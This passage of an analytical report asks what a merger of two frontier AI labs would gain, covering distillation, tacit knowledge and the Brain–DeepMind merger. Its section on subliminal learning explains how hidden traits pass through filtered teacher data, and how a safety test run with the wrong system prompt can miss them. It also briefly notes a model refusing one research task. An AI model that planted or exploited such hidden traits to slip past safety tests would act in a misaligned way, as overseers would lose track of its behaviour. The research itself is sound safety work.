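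Here p(v) and q(v) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token v, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. Suppose the teacher continues "The film was" with "good" half the time, "great" 30% of the time and "fine" 20% of the time. The student would see only one of these words in a single written answer, but the probabilities include all three and how likely each is. Storing the probabilities for a billion tokens of text would take 400 terabytes, assuming a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens and two bytes per probability. Engineers therefore often calculate them during training or keep only a few of them.

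A student that learns only from the teacher's text may never see how to recover from its own mistakes. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher scores it. For each token, the training software compares the two models' log-probabilities:

error = average of [log q(y) − log p(y)] over tokens y written by the student

If a student makes a wrong step in a proof, the teacher gives that step a low probability, and training makes the student less likely to repeat it. The student gets much more detailed feedback than in ordinary reinforcement learning, which often gives only one score for a whole attempt. *SimpleOPD* (2026) shows that the formula amounts to the same divergence with p and q swapped if the tokenizers are identical.

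The swap changes what the student learns. Suppose a teacher uses two methods of solving a problem equally often, and a student uses the first 99% of the time. The original divergence is 1.61, but the swapped one is 0.64. On-policy distillation therefore penalizes a student less for relying on one good method, which can help a student too small to reproduce everything its teacher can do.

### Combining several teachers

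Distillation has long been a way to combine models. Oriol Vinyals, a co-lead of Google's Gemini project, says in The Transcript Desk's *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next* that his first distillation project trained 50 models on 300 million images, with some specialising in cars and others in wild animals, and distilled them into one. He recalls that the distilled model was much more accurate than any single model his team could have trained directly on the images. Google now distils from one excellent teacher model, and a new version of Flash, its smaller model, often beats the previous generation's larger one.

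Many developers have gone back to using several teachers for the last stages of training. They train a specialist teacher for each skill, have one student attempt tasks covering all the skills, and have the matching specialist score each attempt. *Motif 3* (2026) used seven specialists. It used only the probability of each token the student wrote, which avoids the storage problem.

This does not always work, even when the teachers have a common ancestor. *No Pain, More Gain* found that the student sometimes failed to learn some teachers' skills, and that the result depended heavily on the student's starting weights. Training with new teachers can also erode skills the student already has. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) describes a remedy used for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, in which an earlier version of the student is the teacher for anything the specialists do not cover.

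Simpler methods may be enough. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites research in which well-tuned training on teachers' text matched on-policy distillation from several teachers, and averaging weights recovered most of the gain. *Branch and Consolidate* cites a similar result for specialists that stay close to the student. Two rival labs' models would be much further apart, so combining them would probably be harder than in these experiments.

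Distillation would take little compute. For a student with N weights, writing a token takes about 2N operations, scoring it with a teacher of the same size takes another 2N, and updating the student takes 6N. If the student were the invented model with 400 billion weights, ten billion tokens would take 4 × 10²² operations, or about 0.1% of its pretraining run. Generating text uses chips inefficiently, but even if that step needed ten times as much chip time, the total would be only about 0.3% of the pretraining run's.

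A merged lab could also use a teacher model throughout the pretraining of a new model. A teacher as large as the student would add a third to the computing power needed for training, or about 6,700 accelerators for the hypothetical run. Two such teachers would add twice as many.

### Models with different tokenizers

A student model cannot directly copy the probabilities of another lab's teacher model if the two split text into different tokens. For example, if the teacher splits "unbelievable" into "un" and "believable", while the student splits it into "unbeliev" and "able", the teacher's probability for "un" has no counterpart in the student.

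The usual solution is to compare longer pieces of text. *Rethinking Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes running both tokenizers on the student's answer and marking every point where both split the text. Between two marked points, each model's tokens spell out the same text. If the teacher gives "un" a probability of 0.4 and then "believable" 0.5, it gives the whole word 0.2. If the student gives "unbeliev" 0.1 and then "able" 0.9, it gives the word 0.09. Training can then raise the student's probability for the word.

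A simpler method uses only the places where both tokenizers produce the same token, but this discards part of the teacher's feedback. *SimCT* (2026) recovers some of it by also comparing short continuations that both models can write. It outperformed the simpler method on mathematics and coding with three pairs of dissimilar models. In *Beyond Token Alignment*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) add up the student's probabilities for all the tokens that fit what the teacher was about to write. They report gains in mathematics, coding and science, including when a teacher with a trillion weights trained a student with 35 billion.

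Different tokenizers therefore rule out averaging but only make distillation less convenient. Liu and colleagues' largest experiment was still easier than the one a merged lab would face, because a student can learn a lot from a teacher almost 30 times its size. The labs' two flagship models would be about equally good overall, so each could improve the other only in areas where it was stronger.

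### How far has distillation carried outsiders?

Chinese developers' use of American models provides some evidence of what distillation can do. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of using fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to a memo from Fudan University (2026). In September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and called distillation the core of their strategy, "not merely a supplement".

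The agencies inferred this mainly from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, in which the companies collected billions of tokens. Ten billion tokens would be less than a thousandth of the text in the hypothetical pretraining run. But a small amount of text can matter a great deal late in training, so its volume is not enough to determine how much it helped. Measuring that would require training the same model with and without the American outputs, and the agencies reported no such comparison.

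AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 documents, describes how some Chinese researchers distilled American models. In one 2024 project, researchers in Shanghai selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them, and built 10,750 training examples for a Qwen model with 72 billion weights. A US official told Reuters that the government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, citing engineering, algorithms, data and model design as other factors. Reuters wrote that distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities.

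In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert says he thinks distillation mostly helps a model get started in a new field. A developer might collect answers to about a million prompts, but would still have to do a lot of filtering and reinforcement learning. The agencies say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but Lambert thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have made a difference. In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, the blogger Beren (2026) agrees that outputs from frontier models are a very efficient way to start teaching a model to reason, but doubts that Chinese labs would slow down much without them.

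The sceptics have the better argument about how training works, though the agencies may have seen evidence they could not publish. Both sides agree that outputs from a stronger model save time. This suggests that a merged lab could use distillation to quickly give one model a head start in the other's best subjects, but would still need its own tasks and reinforcement learning to surpass both models.

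The merged lab would also have much better access than the Chinese companies did.

| Material | Outsider | Merged lab |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Yes, though terms of use restrict training rival models on them | Yes |
| Full reasoning | Mostly hidden | Yes |
| Probabilities for every token | At most a few | Yes |
| Teacher's scores for the student's own text | Rarely | Yes |
| Earlier versions and specialist models | No | Yes |

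The models' reasoning may be the most valuable item. Lambert writes that the answers would be very hard to train on without it, which is why outsiders work so hard to extract it. Outsiders also can't be sure the answers are genuine, because the agencies advised American companies to subtly alter their responses to suspected distillers.

Even with better access, a merged lab would have to test which of its models worked best as a teacher, and it might be an older or smaller one. Lambert notes that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, and that open projects have struggled to update their methods to use stronger models.

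### Using both models side by side

A merged lab could use both flagship models together from the first day without changing either, for example by routing each request to the model more likely to answer it well. Suppose model A gets 80% of coding questions right and 60% of legal ones, while model B gets 65% and 75%. If customers ask equal numbers of each, either model alone gets 70% right. Perfect routing by subject would raise this to 77.5%, and a router that picked the better model nine times out of ten would reach 76%.

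Routing is less useful within a long conversation. Each model stores what it has read in its own internal form, so after a switch the new model has to read the whole conversation again. The lab also has to keep enough chips running for both models.

Cross-review uses a second model to check the first one's work. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 20 are wrong. A reviewer that catches 70% of the errors and wrongly rejects 10% of the correct answers would approve 72 correct answers and six wrong ones, so about 8% of the approved answers would be wrong. If the model instead reviewed its own work and caught only 40% of the errors, because it tends to repeat the same mistakes, that share would be about 14%. A rival's model may be a better reviewer simply because it learned from different data and makes different mistakes.

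Distillation could weaken this benefit, because models trained on each other's answers might begin to share blind spots. The merged lab would therefore have a reason to keep one of its old models out of this training and use it as an independent reviewer, at least while it could still follow the newer model's work.

Customers can already route queries between models and cross-check their answers by buying from several labs. A merger would mainly add the right to train on the results. The merged lab could give both models the same 100,000 tasks and pick out those that only one solved. If each model solved 10,000 tasks that the other failed, the lab would have 10,000 working solutions to train each model on, all for tasks it had failed. One model could also write new tasks in the subjects where the other was weakest. Lambert says good prompts are often the hardest part of a training set to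 get.

### Traits that pass on by accident

A student model can pick up traits from its teacher that the developers didn't intend. Some Chinese models have called themselves Claude, which Lambert attributes to training on Claude's reasoning. That kind of trait is visible in the text, so a filter can remove at least some of it. Experiments on subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues first reported in 2025, found that students can also pick up traits that are much harder to see.

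*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves owls and then ask it to continue lists of numbers. They discard any answer containing anything but numbers and train a student model on the rest. The instruction about owls isn't in the student's training data, but the student often starts naming the owl as its favourite animal.

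The effect is strongest when the teacher and student have the same base model. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. The instruction shifts the teacher's internal values in a particular direction, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. The student learns a similar shift by imitating those numbers, and if it has the same base model, that shift also makes it prefer owls. When the researchers undid the shift in a trained student, more than half of the effect disappeared. Another base model represents owls differently, so imitating the same numbers would not normally produce the same preference.

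Researchers disagree about how much this matters in ordinary training. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) link it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that leaves the original weights alone and learns a small addition to them. The size of that addition depends on a setting called the rank. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, a rank of 1 means learning 8,192 numbers instead of 16.8 million. They found that the effect was strongest at middling ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights.

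Feng and colleagues repeated the comparison with a suitable learning rate for each rank and found a different pattern: lower ranks always passed on more of the trait. After training on 25,800 number lists from a teacher that loved cats, a student with a rank of 1 named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student that had trained all its weights. But the effect grew with the number of different examples, and full training could pass on the trait given far more data. A frontier lab has that much more data, so full training may not protect it.

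Nief and colleagues also found that a hidden trait could depend on the system prompt, the instructions that come before a conversation. They trained a student model on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves, using a system prompt that called the student ChatGPT. The student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers to test questions when given the same prompt, but in only 0.9% when the prompt called it Qwen. A safety test that used the wrong prompt could miss such a trait.

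For a merged lab, copying between GPT and Claude would carry less of this risk than copying between two versions of Claude, but would not remove it, since Feng and colleagues found weak transfer between different base models. They also discuss phantom transfer, a variant in which the teacher answers ordinary questions and a filter removes any mention of the thing it favours. The teacher's preferences have still passed between different models, probably because the filtered answers contain faint hints that a careful reader can often spot.

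The risk would increase once the merged lab had a common base model. If it trained several specialists from that base and distilled them into one student, the teachers and student would share an ancestor, which makes hidden traits easiest to pass on. A flaw in the coding specialist could then affect how the student behaved in other subjects, even if the training text looked harmless. The lab could reduce the risk by taking some training text from the other lab's old model, or by testing each specialist for unwanted traits before using it as a teacher.

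### Would the labs' safety work survive?

Each lab's safety results apply only to the model it tested. If Claude refused to help with a certain attack 99% of the time, the merged lab could not use that figure to predict how often a student model trained partly on Claude's answers would refuse. It would have to run every test again on the successor model. But it could reuse both labs' tests and would know both labs' past failures, so it might test the successor more thoroughly than either lab could alone.

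Safety monitors that read a model's internal activations would also need replacing, because the successor would represent the same ideas differently. Filters that read a model's text could work on the successor with little change.

Developers can distil good behaviour in the same way as other skills. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model distilled from two teachers, one specialised in reasoning and working as an agent, the other in helpfulness, safety and conversation. The developers could train and check each teacher separately, then let the student learn from whichever suited the task. A merged lab could use Claude or GPT as the second kind of teacher and keep much of that model's manner.

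But choosing the teacher by task could leave gaps in the student's safety training. If only the agent specialist scored the student's work as an agent, the safety specialist would never correct a dangerous shortcut in that work. Such a gap can be hard to see in an average. If a student recovered all of its teachers' ability in four areas but only 60% in safety, its average recovery would still be 92%. The lab would need to set a separate minimum for safety and measure safety on the long tasks where the model can do the most damage.

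Later training could undo what the student had learned. Feng and colleagues cite an experiment in which fine-tuning a model to write insecure code made it behave badly in many unrelated situations. A merged lab would train its successor model on thousands of tasks from both labs, and a few bad ones might have a similar effect. The lab would therefore have to test the model's character after distillation and again at the end of training.

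The two models' characters could conflict, just as the labs' human ratings could. Suppose one model refuses a borderline request 90% of the time and the other refuses it 10% of the time. A student trained to copy their average would refuse half the time, more or less at random, which neither lab intended. The merged lab could choose one model as the teacher for all such requests, or train the successor on the new instructions it wrote for its raters. It would be safer to keep the old models in service until the successor had passed its tests.

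## Can training know-how and research habits be moved between teams?

A merged lab could copy both labs' code, data and weights within weeks, but its researchers would still have to learn how the other side used them. Much of this knowledge is tacit, meaning that people use it but have not written it down or cannot. Studies of laser builders and nuclear weapons designers suggest that tacit knowledge spreads slowly, mostly through people who have done the work themselves. AI labs have an advantage over laser builders because they can copy working software exactly. Their models may also be learning some of the researchers' judgement.

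### Where the idea comes from

In *Tacit Knowing* (1962), the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi observed that people can ride a bicycle without being able to explain how they keep their balance. A cyclist relies on many small movements while attending to the ride as a whole, and concentrating on any one movement can spoil the ride. Medical students likewise learn the symptoms of a disease from textbooks, but learn to recognise it in a patient only by practising under a teacher. Polanyi also cited experiments in which people saw nonsense syllables, some of them followed by an electric shock. They soon began to expect the shock at the right moments, but when asked which syllables had warned them, they named the wrong ones.

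Polanyi also had a political reason to like the idea. As Dennis explains in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, he feared state control of science, and no government could take over knowledge this personal. Later researchers looked for evidence of tacit knowledge in laboratories.

### Copying a laser

In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. It was fairly cheap, and someone who had already built one could make a simple version in a few days. For *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins interviewed scientists at seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. He later interviewed scientists at the North American laboratories that had helped them.

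Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried. Those who succeeded had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with a laboratory that already had one. He also heard of two failed attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser.

The written instructions left out details that nobody had recognised as important. Physics Today's *Q&A* with Collins gives an example. People working from a circuit diagram naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire to the top electrode too long for the laser to work. A visitor to a successful laboratory would have seen a metal frame holding the capacitor close to the electrode.

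Instructions could also make an unimportant detail look essential. One laboratory received equations for the shape of the electrodes and got the impression that it had to follow them very precisely, which it could not do. Another British laboratory built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape, and an American one did so with aluminium banister rail. Collins estimated that asking another British laboratory could have saved about six months and £2,000.

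They did not ask each other, partly because they were competing. Nearly everyone told Collins that visitors were welcome to look around, but some answered only the questions they were asked, and visitors could not ask about a detail if they did not know it mattered. The most helpful British laboratory was a government one so far ahead of the universities that it had little to fear from them. A merger would put rival researchers under the same management, but they would still have a reason to hold things back if the two former labs were competing for chips or to have their work used in the next model.

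Collins studied only one device, which he chose because it suited his argument, and he acknowledged that it was not typical of science. His later study, *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001), examined Russian measurements of how long a sapphire crystal goes on vibrating. Western laboratories could not repeat them for years, until scientists from Glasgow and Moscow had visited each other. Yet he suggested that a small addition to experimental reports would make results easier to repeat, so some "tacit" knowledge could be written down and is simply missing from the paper.

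### Copying a bomb

Designing nuclear weapons is closer to training a frontier model, because both are large, secret projects with few full-scale tests. MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* includes his study with Graham Spinardi, which draws on the history of the first atomic bombs, interviews with nearly fifty current or retired weapons laboratory staff, and the record of other countries' programmes.

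The nuclear weapons designers had computer programs of up to a million lines, but said they still needed judgement to know when to trust them. A new designer took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. One designer had tried to write a classified textbook but failed because the subject was "too dynamic". The United States never had more than about eighty fully experienced designers. However, some of this testimony came from people arguing against a nuclear test ban, who had a reason to stress how much they learned from testing.

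The history of other countries' programmes does not depend on the designers' opinions. The table uses MacKenzie's dates, some of which are approximate.

| Country | Start | First test | Years | Help with the design from an earlier programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | None |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | A detailed description from a spy, but no people |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Over twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos, and a manual they compiled from memory |
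| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | None known |
| China | 1955 | 1964 | 9 | A few shredded but readable Soviet documents |

The Soviet Union and Britain both took longer to copy the American plutonium bomb than the Americans had taken to invent it. MacKenzie argues that they had to recreate much of the know-how. But they also had to produce plutonium, and Britain had fewer resources, so we cannot tell from the dates how much of the delay came from missing know-how. France took only as long as Britain, even though the French physicists on the American project had helped to produce bomb material, not to design weapons. MacKenzie also concedes that all these countries seem to have succeeded in their first test, which would be surprising if nobody could build a bomb without personal instruction.

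Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, had full access to documents from the first, Los Alamos, but few experienced people. Its first two tests, in 1953, failed badly. They used an untried material, so an overambitious design may have contributed to the failures as well as inexperience. Dennis concludes that a programme without tacit knowledge will probably fail more often at first, cost more and take longer, but will rarely have to stop. For a merged lab, though, a year's delay could put it well behind its remaining rivals.

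Missing know-how is also easy to underestimate. The 1942 plan for Los Alamos covered 43 scientists, assistants and secretaries, but less than three years later the laboratory had about 3,000 technical staff. The physicist Eugene Wigner had told a colleague that building the bomb would be easy once there was enough plutonium. The physics was largely known, but the engineering took far more work than the physicists expected.

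### What is tacit in training a frontier model?

Outsiders have not been able to study frontier labs as closely as Collins studied the laser builders, but they can infer from the training process where researchers are likely to need judgement that is hard to write down.

Researchers need this know-how to choose which techniques to use in larger models. Suppose a new optimiser, the rule for adjusting the weights, reduces the error of a model with a billion weights by 2%, but its benefit halves every time the model becomes ten times larger. A new type of layer reduces the error by 0.8% at every size. At 400 billion weights, the optimiser's benefit has shrunk to about 0.33%, so the layer is the better choice. A few small runs might not reveal the trend, but a researcher who had seen the benefits of similar optimisers shrink might suspect it.

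Engineers also need judgement to read the error curve. Suppose the error suddenly jumps during the hypothetical 52-day run on 20,000 accelerators. If the engineers go back to a checkpoint immediately, they lose one hour of training. If they wait six hours to see whether the error recovers, they lose nothing if it does and seven hours if it doesn't. Waiting is better only if the chance of recovery is above 6/7, or about 86%. A manual can contain this formula, but someone still has to estimate the chance from the shape of the curve and from earlier jumps. This is a little like medical diagnosis, which Polanyi thought doctors could learn only through practice.

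Work on data requires similar judgement. Someone who has read thousands of training examples may notice, before any test shows it, that a batch will teach the model a bad habit. In Interconnects' *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)*, Nathan Lambert writes that data work often improves a model the most, though few people find it glamorous. He considers the shortage of people willing to keep running data experiments the biggest bottleneck after computing power.

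Researchers also have to know which past results to ignore. A lab's records may list an idea as a failure when the real problem was a bug, and perhaps only the people who ran the experiment remember that. Recorded successes can also be due to chance. Suppose a test score varies by 0.3 points (one standard deviation) between identical runs. A useless change would then appear to gain at least 0.4 points about one time in six, so a team that tried twenty such changes would expect three or four to look that good. A researcher from the other lab, reading the records for the first time, might waste months on them.

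### How much can teams write down?

Engineers can record a training run in great detail. Meta published the notes its engineers kept while training OPT-175B, a language model released in 2022. The notes cover hardware failures, jumps in the error, and decisions to return to an earlier checkpoint and change the settings. Another team can learn from the notes what the engineers tried, but it will be harder for that team to tell which jumps in its own run need the same treatment.

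The reports on open models from 2025 and 2026 are closer to recipes. The Olmo 3 report describes how its developers removed duplicates from their web pages, and the Motif 3 report covers how its developers combined seven specialist teachers. A good recipe can save a lot of work. Lambert reports that Tülu 3, an open project to improve existing models after pretraining, took a team of more than 20 about four months in 2024, and that they tested about 1,000 versions of their models, including hundreds of experimental training runs. He thinks two to four focused engineers could now apply the same methods. He estimates that advancing the frontier takes ten times the resources of repeating well-documented work.

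Tülu 3 also shows why a recipe may not be enough after a merger. The team ran about 80% of its experiments on a model with 8 billion weights, and the results usually carried over to larger versions. Lambert found it harder to move the methods to a different base model. A merged lab would have to do this if it applied Anthropic's post-training methods to a model OpenAI had pretrained.

Software is still easier to copy than a laser. A merged lab could run one team's code on the same chips with the same data and settings, including settings nobody knew were important. It would need the original team's know-how mainly when something changed, such as the chips, the size of the model or the data. A full merger might change all of these at once. Letting each team train on its own system while people from the other lab worked alongside it, and changing a system only once those people understood it,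 would be safer.

### What do new labs and fast followers show?

Some new labs took only two or three years to reach the frontier, which suggests that tacit knowledge is not a serious barrier. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and its Claude 3 Opus was about as good as OpenAI's GPT-4 in March 2024. Elon Musk announced xAI in July 2023 with researchers from OpenAI, DeepMind and other leading labs, and in February 2025 it released Grok 3, which came close to the best models of the time.

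Both cases suggest that a small group of experienced people can take a lot of know-how with them, even without their old employer's code. But xAI also had one of the world's largest clusters, so extra computing power may have made up for some of the know-how it lacked. A new lab also has an easier task than a merged one because it can choose a single way of working from the start and hire people who like it.

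DeepSeek got close to the frontier with much less personal contact. The Chinese lab started in 2023, hired mostly from Chinese universities, and in January 2025 released R1, a reasoning model that performed close to OpenAI's o1. Its researchers could learn from published papers, open software and probably other models' answers, although how much each helped is unclear. They also knew that such a model was possible, just as every country after the United States knew that an atomic bomb was possible. DeepSeek's success is therefore good evidence that a capable team can catch up without personal instruction, but weaker evidence about how to stay ahead.

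Hiring famous researchers does not always work. In August 2026 Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* reported that Meta had spent heavily on leading researchers, but several soon left. Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, had lost four of its co-founders within a year. Axios points out that research programmes depend on trust, institutional knowledge and long-standing teams. A researcher who moves alone can bring an idea for a better training method but leaves behind the colleagues who know how to build and test it.

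So many people move between AI labs that a merger might transfer fewer secrets than outsiders expect. Noam Shazeer left Google for OpenAI in summer 2026, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work at Google DeepMind, went to Anthropic. Axios describes the leading labs as one tightly connected ecosystem. A merged lab would gain more from what departing staff cannot take with them, such as code, complete experiment records and intact teams. It would lose some of that benefit if key people left. Studies of acquisitions have also found that inventors who stay often produce less afterwards.

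### Has some of the judgement moved into models?

Tacit knowledge can be built into machines. Dennis recounts that when biologists began to use PCR, a method of copying DNA, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands". Manufacturers later built the technique into equipment that ordinary staff could use. AI models may similarly make skill in choosing experiments available to more researchers.

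*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this with eight open-ended research problems, such as selecting pretraining data and fine-tuning a model. The model being tested described an experiment, and a separate coding agent wrote the code, ran it and reported the result. The model then chose the next experiment. Every model used the same coding agent, so the models' own coding skill should have made little difference. Each attempt could use 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. The 24 human experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, worked under the same conditions without AI advice. At least two experts attempted each problem, and the best attempt became the standard.

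The score is the chip time the best expert needed to reach a given result, divided by the time the model needed. If the expert used 40 hours of chip time and the model 20, the model would score 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, and cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert. The best models' score has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Jaffe and Sherburn trust this trend more than any single model's score, because results differed greatly between problems. Opus 5.5 refused to attempt one of the eight problems, but excluding that problem for everyone barely changed its score.

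Research judgement that a model has learned would be easy to share. A merged lab could give both teams the same research assistant on the first day, but each lab could do that without merging. A merger would mainly add more records for the assistant to learn from. In another part of the study, models predicted the results of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and the results of earlier ones. The best models closed about half the gap between the accuracy of guessing that the score would stay the same and the limit set by random variation. Two frontier labs' private records, including their failures, might help a model predict better and help researchers avoid pointless runs.

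The study is weaker evidence about large frontier runs because each experiment used a single chip and usually got a clear score within minutes. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four problems, the score of an older model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few problems the drop could be chance. The models also mostly combined known methods. None of their 540 final submissions contained an entirely new component, but neither did any of the experts'.

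The experts were still better at judging whether a result was real. The strongest first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, then ignored any gain smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random starting point. But the experts' habit is easy to describe, so a merged lab could write it into the instructions for its researchers and agents.

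Choosing an experiment is also different from choosing a problem. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* compares the two to choosing how to climb a mountain and choosing which mountain to climb. *TasteVal* tests only the choice of experiment. Anthropic came closer to testing the choice of problem, using 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Claude Fable 5 preferred the same proposal as experienced researchers 60% of the time, while other human researchers would agree with them an estimated 77% of the time. Random choices would agree 50% of the time. But the experienced researchers might be wrong about some of the proposals, since nobody compared the proposals' actual results.

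### Which research habits would collide?

The two teams might disagree about who decides what goes into a model. Lambert, who has talked privately with leaders at frontier labs, thinks the best labs let training results guide their managers. Managers can move people and chips to a priority, but they get into trouble when they insist on a technical choice that experiments don't support. Labs sometimes do a "yolo run", in which they try an ambitious set of changes together without testing each one thoroughly. If five changes each have an independent 80% chance of working, all five will work only about a third of the time. Researchers used to careful testing might consider yolo runs reckless, even if their new colleagues think the runs save weeks.

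A merger would also make it harder to keep the central team small. Lambert writes that labs can easily add people to collect data or build tests, but not to make the final decisions about a model's architecture and data. He warns against forcing individuals' contributions into a model or letting teams fight for a place in it. A merged lab would be under particular pressure to include something from each side, because that would look fair. It would do better to test the two sides' methods against each other and accept that one former lab might contribute most of the first joint model. Google faced a clash of research cultures when it merged Brain and DeepMind.

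Secrecy would also cause conflict between the teams. Lambert recommends removing barriers so that people can quickly build on each other's successes. But labs have a good reason to restrict access to their best methods, since any employee might soon work for a competitor. Axios reports that more than 400 former Apple employees work at OpenAI, and that Apple is suing OpenAI for allegedly obtaining confidential information from job applicants. The merged lab could open most experiment records to all its researchers but restrict access to the weights and a few especially valuable methods. If it restricted everything that either lab had kept secret, the two teams would learn little from each other.

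The labs would also need a common policy on publishing. Google has published detailed results for DiLoCo, its method of training across distant sites, including tests in which it did worse than ordinary training. OpenAI and Anthropic publish much less about how they pretrain their current models. Researchers who want public credit might leave if the merged lab adopted the more secretive policy, while others might object to giving competitors useful results. A fixed delay before publication might satisfy both groups if managers released the papers when the delay ended.

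Standards for releasing a model would be harder to combine, because they affect both safety and revenue. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have a framework for deciding which dangerous abilities to test for and what protections a model needs. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task in 30% of attempts, and one lab requires extra protections above 20% while the other requires them above 40%. Using the stricter of the two limits would be the safest way to start, but the merged lab would also have to check that both teams ran the test the same way. A model is more likely to complete a task if it gets ten tries instead of one, so the lab with the higher limit might in practice have the stricter test.

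Safety reviewers in a merged lab would need clear authority to delay a release. Lambert warns that labs fail when senior managers hold up a model until it includes their own team's results. A merged lab would have twice as many managers who might do this, and it could respond by letting fewer people block a release. If it also took that power from safety reviewers, it would lose a protection that at least one of the former labs may have relied on. It should decide who can stop a release, and on what evidence, before the first joint model is ready and both teams are eager to launch it.

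## What happened when Google merged Brain and DeepMind?

In April 2023 Google merged its two AI labs, Brain and DeepMind, into Google DeepMind. This is the closest precedent for a merger of frontier labs, because both had trained large language models and now had to build one together. The merged lab released its first model eight months later and led the field in late 2025. In 2026 it fell behind again and lost three of the four people who had led the project.

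| Date | Months after the merger | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 0 | Google merges Brain and DeepMind |
| December 2023 | 8 | Google releases the first Gemini models |
| April 2024 | 12 | The remaining model builders in Google Research join Google DeepMind |
| October 2024 | 18 | The team behind the Gemini app joins too |
| November 2025 | 31 | Gemini 3 takes the lead |
| June 2026 | 38 | Gemini 3.5 Pro misses its first release date |
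| August 2026 | 40 | Demis Hassabis gives up the CEO role, and Jeff Dean leaves |
| September 2026 | 41 | Google unveils Gemini 4 |

### Two labs with their own models

Google bought DeepMind, a London company, in 2014. According to *A Story of Fall and Rise*, DeepMind kept considerable independence and built its own models, including Gopher, Chinchilla and Flamingo. Brain was part of Google Research in California, where Dean helped guide the development of the PaLM language models. Other teams there worked on models that could also handle images.

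Dean, who had co-founded Brain, told the podcast Latent Space that he wrote a short memo calling it "stupid" to split chips and good researchers among these projects. He proposed a single model that would handle text, images and other media from the start. In the joint interview with Gemini's leaders published by The Transcript Desk, he said that the teams with the best ideas weren't really collaborating. He chose the name Gemini, Latin for twins, partly because of the two labs.

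Brain gave everyone a quota of chips, which made very large runs difficult. If a lab gives 100 teams 200 chips each, they can all experiment, but none can start a run that needs 20,000. David Luan, who had worked at both OpenAI and Google, argued that OpenAI had an advantage because it was willing to bet everything on one project. Jeff Dean told the Latent Space podcast that he somewhat agreed.

DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla research found that a lab with more computing power should increase model size and training text in about equal proportion. Training takes 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens, so twice the computing power allows about 1.4 times as many of each. If two labs had split the computing power for the invented run equally instead of pooling it, each could have trained a model with about 283 billion weights on 10.6 trillion tokens, rather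 than one with 400 billion weights on 15 trillion between them.

### A merger in several steps

Work on Gemini began in early 2023, according to Oriol Vinyals, who had led some of DeepMind's efforts to build general models. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, and Demis Hassabis announced the merger that April in *Google DeepMind*. Hassabis became chief executive of the new lab, and Jeff Dean became chief scientist for both Google DeepMind and Google Research. Dean also took charge of Google's most important AI projects, starting with the models that became Gemini. He reported to Pichai rather than Hassabis, even though he was leading the lab's main project.

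Some staff were already demoralised by Google's rush to catch up with OpenAI, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Fortune (2023). A few months later, The Information described two teams with "distinct cultures and code" that were settling differences on issues from programming to remote work. Hundreds of people were preparing Gemini for release that autumn, and the first models came out in December, eight months after the merger. That was fast, but the project had started before the merger, and Google could release a model long before the two labs had finished combining their work.

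The merger had also left some important teams outside the new lab. In April 2024, Pichai announced in *Building for our AI future* that all the model builders still in Google Research would move to Google DeepMind, which would put the most compute-intensive work in one place. He also moved Google Research's responsible-AI teams there to bring them closer to the people building the models. This can give safety staff earlier access to a model, but it also puts them under managers who want to release it.

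In October 2024 Pichai moved the team behind the Gemini chatbot from Google's search and advertising unit to Google DeepMind. The Information wrote that this corrected a mistake in the original merger, which had put Hassabis in charge of AI research but not of how Google released AI products. The separation also mattered to the researchers. Dean said that developers learn where a model falls short by watching how people use it.

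Hassabis later said DeepMind took 12 to 18 months to work out how to be Google's "engine room", supplying models to the rest of the company, according to 肖圆's *谷歌AI人事动荡* (2026). If he was counting from the merger, that period ended between April and October 2024, when Google made these last two changes.

### Joining the code and the chips

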